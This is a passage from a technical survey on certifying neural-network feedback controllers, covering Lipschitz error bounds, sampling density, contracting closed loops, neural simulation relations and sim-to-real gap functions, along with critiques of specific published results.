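For the reactor, Alsmeier and colleagues chose η_D = 0.01 and L_net = 3.5, and estimated L_law as 3.15. This gives r = 0.006, and covering the region at that spacing took 6.4 million training points. The original controller needs about 21 ms per command, so computing a command for every point would take about 37 hours on a single processor core.

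The trained network's largest error at a training point was 0.0014. The formula bounds the error everywhere by about 0.041, almost all of which comes from the spacing between training points. In 100 simulated runs of 160 steps each, the largest error was 0.0009, and neither controller broke a constraint. The network averaged 0.59 ms per command, about 35 times faster than the original controller. For the drone, the network was about 80 times faster.

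The 2025 study by Alsmeier and colleagues used the same formula with far fewer training points. The table compares that study's better pendulum network with the two networks from 2026.

| System | State variables | Training points | Network's Lipschitz constant | Largest error at a training point | Allowed error | Steps that broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2025) | 2 | 350 | 208 | 1.82 | none set | 40% |
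| Drone (2026) | 2 | 1.2 million | 23 | 1.92 | 3 | none |
| Reactor (2026) | 4 | 6.4 million | 3.5 | 0.0014 | 0.05 | none |

With the pendulum network's values, guaranteeing an error of at most 3 would take more than 390,000 points, even if the original controller's steepness were zero. The 2025 controller also had no tightened limits to absorb the error, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra data.

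The two theorems also make different assumptions about the original controller. The 2025 theorem requires a Lipschitz constant that holds over the whole region, but a predictive controller's output can change abruptly where the plan meets a different constraint. The 2026 theorem allows these abrupt changes if the points where they occur have zero total volume and the plant has continuously distributed noise, so that the state lands on such a point with probability zero.

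Near these places, the formula works only if a nearby training point lies on the same smooth piece of the control law. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense coverage alone does not ensure this, and that the spacing has to be chosen partly by judgement. They estimated L_law from slopes measured at 10,000 points. The reactor result would still hold if the true value were as high as about 4.6, 45% above their estimate. The small errors in the test runs are encouraging, but they don't rule out a steeper slope elsewhere, so the certificate still depends on the estimate.

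The number of points limits the method to small systems. At the reactor's spacing, a regular grid over all four concentration ranges has about 20 million points. With six concentrations, the grid would have about 300 billion, and computing the commands at 21 ms each would take about 190 years.

### Limiting the steepness during training

To keep L_net at 3.5 or below, Alsmeier and colleagues limit the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. Whenever training makes the weights too large, a projection step brings them back within the limit. The product is often a loose bound for a finished network, but it works better as a limit during training because it restricts training to networks with a small product. The reactor network ended with a product of 3.4999. The penalties on large weights in the 2025 study also reduce steepness, but they don't enforce a fixed limit.

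Limiting the network's steepness greatly reduces the data needed in the running example. The sawtooth network has a Lipschitz constant of 66, and bounding its error by 0.055 took 1,387 training points. If training limits the constant to 3.5 and reaches an error of 0.01 at every training point, 179 points are enough to guarantee η = 0.05.

Too low a limit on the Lipschitz constant makes the network inaccurate. For x between −1.1 and 1.1, the law u = −3x changes by 6.6, while a network with a Lipschitz constant of 2 can change by at most 4.4. Its error must therefore reach at least 1.1 somewhere, far above the 0.077 allowed in the running example at a sampling period of 0.01 s. The reactor network's limit was slightly above the estimated steepness of the original law, and its largest training error was only 0.3% of the command range. In that example, the guarantee reduced accuracy only slightly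 but required a large data set and a more cautious controller.

Engineers can also build a safety condition into the network. Mestres and colleagues mention two recent methods, HardNet and Π-net, that force a network's output to satisfy linear inequalities at every state. If these inequalities keep the state in a safe set, and the controller is locally Lipschitz, the continuous loop is safe without any bound on η. But the controller may not be smooth. A sampled program also enforces the inequalities only when it computes a new output, so the hold error remains.

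### Training within a contracting loop

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant does not by itself make the closed loop contract. The controller u = 0 has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but it leaves the plant x' = x + u unstable. One solution is to keep a control law that is known to work and let the network add a limited correction.

In the running example, let the controller be u = −3x + s(x), where s is a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and s(0) = 0. Subtracting the network's output at zero ensures that s(0) = 0. The closed loop is x' = −2x + s(x). Since s changes the slope by at most 1, any two runs converge at a rate of at least 1, and |x| never grows. The continuous loop is therefore safe and contracting for every such network.

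The hold error is larger than before because the controller may be steeper. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 4 and the state's speed is at most 5, so the tolerance is 4 · 5 · h/1 = 20h. The check passes for sampling periods below 0.005 s, compared with 0.017 s for the law alone. The engineer must therefore sample more than three times as fast, but can retrain the network without repeating the comparison, as long as it stays within the limit.

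The same idea works for the cart from the earlier section, where p' = v and v' = −p − v, but the correction has to be smaller. Adding a network s(p, v) to the control changes the contraction rate in the weighted distance from 0.5 to at least 0.5 − √2 · L_s, where L_s is the network's Lipschitz constant, so the loop still contracts if L_s is below about 0.35. Such a network can make small adjustments to the original control law but can't replace it with a very different strategy.

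### Learning a relation between two systems

Researchers can also train a network to represent the relation itself. Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, start with a source system that has a trusted controller and want a different target system to follow it. They train two networks:

- The relation network gives each pair of states, one from each system, a score between 0 and 1. A pair counts as matched if its score is at least 0.5 and the two outputs are at most ε apart.
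- The interface network takes both states and the source's command, and returns a command for the target.

If every initial source state has a match, and the interface leads every matched pair to another matched pair for every source command, the target can stay within ε of the source forever. This is an approximate simulation, so a safety proof for the source can also apply to the target.

The interface can supply the contraction that the trusted controller lacks. Suppose both systems follow x' = x + u, and the source is at x̂ with command û. The interface u = û − 3(x − x̂) makes the gap x − x̂ shrink as e^(−2t), whatever û is, so even the steep sawtooth network could control the source. However, the interface uses the source's state, so the program on the target has to simulate the source while it runs.

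Nadali and colleagues prove the conditions everywhere by dividing the space of pairs into small cubes and testing the centre of each one. If the cubes have sides of length e, every pair is within e/2 of its cube's centre in each variable, so its score differs from the centre's score by at most L_V · e/2, where L_V is the relation network's Lipschitz constant. The scores at the centres must therefore exceed 0.5 by at least this amount. Similar conditions cover the outputs and the next states. The method needs simulators and Lipschitz constants for both systems, but not their equations.

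The number of cubes grows exponentially with the total number of state variables in the two systems. In the first experiment, a car model with five variables follows a simpler one with three, so each pair of states has eight variables, and halving the spacing multiplies the number of cubes by 2^8 = 256. Only pairs whose positions agree to within the tolerance of 0.02 in each of the two coordinates matter, and they fill a volume of about 1.02. At the reported spacing of 0.002, covering that volume takes 1.02/0.002^8, or about 4 × 10^21, cubes.

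Nadali and colleagues report only 5 × 10^7 samples for this experiment. Spread over the same volume, these would be about 0.11 apart, but their conditions allow a spacing of at most about 0.0145. Even at that maximum, the proof would take about 5 × 10^14 cubes, ten million times the number of samples they report.

Two other published details conflict with the proof. The condition for matched pairs requires the score to rise at every step by a fixed margin, which is 0.3 for the car. An initial pair must score at least 0.8, so the next pair would have to score at least 1.1, but scores can't exceed 1. This is easy to repair, because with the car's reported constants the next pair only needs to score at least 0.53.

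The second conflict is more serious. The interface network's reported Lipschitz constant is about 0.00008, so its commands vary by less than 0.001 over the whole region. Suppose the source car starts from the same state in two runs and steers for one second, as far left as possible in one and as far right as possible in the other. The two runs end 0.44 apart. The target car receives almost the same commands in both runs and ends in almost the same place, so it can't be within 0.02 of the source both times. If the reported constant is correct, the interface can't follow every source controller, although the theorem guarantees that it can.

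Training took 20 minutes for the car and 12 hours for a double pendulum, which used 1.5 million samples and a tolerance of 0.05. Nadali and colleagues show simulated runs, including one of 1,000 steps in which the source car avoids an unsafe area. These runs illustrate the idea, but the published figures do not support a proof for the car. Nadali and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited for systems with more variables because the number of samples grows exponentially. A suitable relation may exist even if training does not converge.

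### Measuring the gap to the physical plant

The physical plant may have more friction, a weaker motor or a heavier load than the model. Engineers can measure the difference with conformance tests, in which the model and the plant start from the same states and receive the same commands.

Such tests can support a statistical guarantee. Suppose an engineer makes 99 independent runs, with starting states and conditions drawn at random. The probability that the next run, drawn in the same way, deviates more than all 99 is at most 1%. The guarantee no longer applies if the machine wears out or carries a load not included in the tests.

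A single number for the whole region can be too pessimistic, because a model may be accurate at low speed and poor at high speed. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, therefore train a network to bound the gap as a function of the state and the command. They compare a simple model with a detailed simulator that stands in for the physical plant:

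1. They run both for one sampling period from a grid of states, with a grid of commands, and record the differences between the next states.
2. They train a network whose output is at least as large as every recorded difference, with a limit on its Lipschitz constant.
3. They add an allowance for states and commands between the grid points. It depends on the spacing, the network's Lipschitz constant, and an estimate of how quickly the gap itself can change.

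They then design a controller for the simple model that still works if each next state is off by any amount up to this bound. In one test, a simulated wheeled robot had to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. It reached the target with the controller designed using the bound, but hit an obstacle with the one designed without it. In a second test, only the controller designed using the bound kept a simulated pendulum within its permitted range of angles.

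The bound for the wheeled robot is loose. At the grid points, the gap network's output is at most 0.11 in one direction and 0.08 in the other, presumably in metres. The allowance for the space between grid points adds about 0.2 to each, which brings the bound to about 0.3 in each direction, roughly the farthest the robot can move in one sampling period. Most of the allowance comes from the steepness permitted for the gap network. Data collection and training took about a day and a half for a model with two state variables and two commands.

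### When the same command gives different results

The 2025 method assumes that the simulator always gives the same next state for the same state and command. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) tests a controller from an earlier study that made the same assumption. The test used a simulator with random effects, which the earlier guarantee did not cover. A simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs started from the same state.

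Sangeerth and colleagues now bound the gap between the model's next state and the simulator's average next state. They estimate this average from N repeated runs at each grid point and bound its error with Chebyshev's inequality. If the simulator's next state has variance V, the estimate is off by more than δ with probability at most V/(Nδ²). Their proof also needs a similar estimate for states between grid points, with twice this failure probability. For a standard deviation of 0.01 and δ = 0.01, 300 runs keep the total failure probability for one state variable to at most 1%.

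This calculation applies to one state-command pair at a time, but the proof uses it as if it covered all the sampled pairs at once. A joint guarantee requires adding up the failure probabilities of all the pairs. With 10,000 pairs, keeping the total at 1% would take 3 million repeated runs per pair instead of 300.

As in the earlier results for noisy systems, a bound on the average gap doesn't limit the gap in individual runs. If random effects push a robot 0.1 m to the left in half the runs and 0.1 m to the right in the other half, the average gap is zero, but every run is off by 0.1 m. A proof that every run is safe therefore also needs a bound on the noise.

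### Adding the measured gap to the tolerance

In a contracting loop, a model error that moves the state by at most γ in each sampling period builds up in the same way as rounding errors. It adds at most

γ / (1 − e^(−λh))

to the tolerance at the sampling instants. In the running example with h = 0.01 s, holding the output takes up 0.06 of the safety margin of 0.1. The remaining 0.04 allows a model error of only about 0.0008 per period, because the sum can grow to about 50 times the error of a single period.

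An engineer can also express the model error as a difference d in the plant's rate of change. In the running example, d acts the same way as the network error η, so their sum η + d has to stay below about 0.077. If the physical plant follows x' = 1.05x + u instead of x' = x + u, then d is at most 0.05 for |x| ≤ 1, and η has to stay below about 0.027.

A 5% error in the motor's strength has a larger effect. If the plant follows x' = x + 0.95u, the command −3x is too weak by up to 0.15, and the check fails. The continuous loop becomes x' = −1.85x, which is still safe. If the engineer knows the cause of the error, correcting the model and repeating the calculation is better than treating the error as an unknown disturbance.

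The same calculation works for any measured gap, but its result is only as reliable as the measurement. Both studies of gap functions used data from simulators, and Sangeerth and Jagtap leave tests on real machines to future work. Extending measurements to untested states also requires a limit on how quickly the gap changes, which Sangeerth and Jagtap estimate from the same kind of data. On a physical robot this limit may not exist, because a foot hitting the ground or a wheel starting to slip can change the motion abruptly. The engineer then needs a separate model for each kind of contact, or test evidence that the robot avoids such events.
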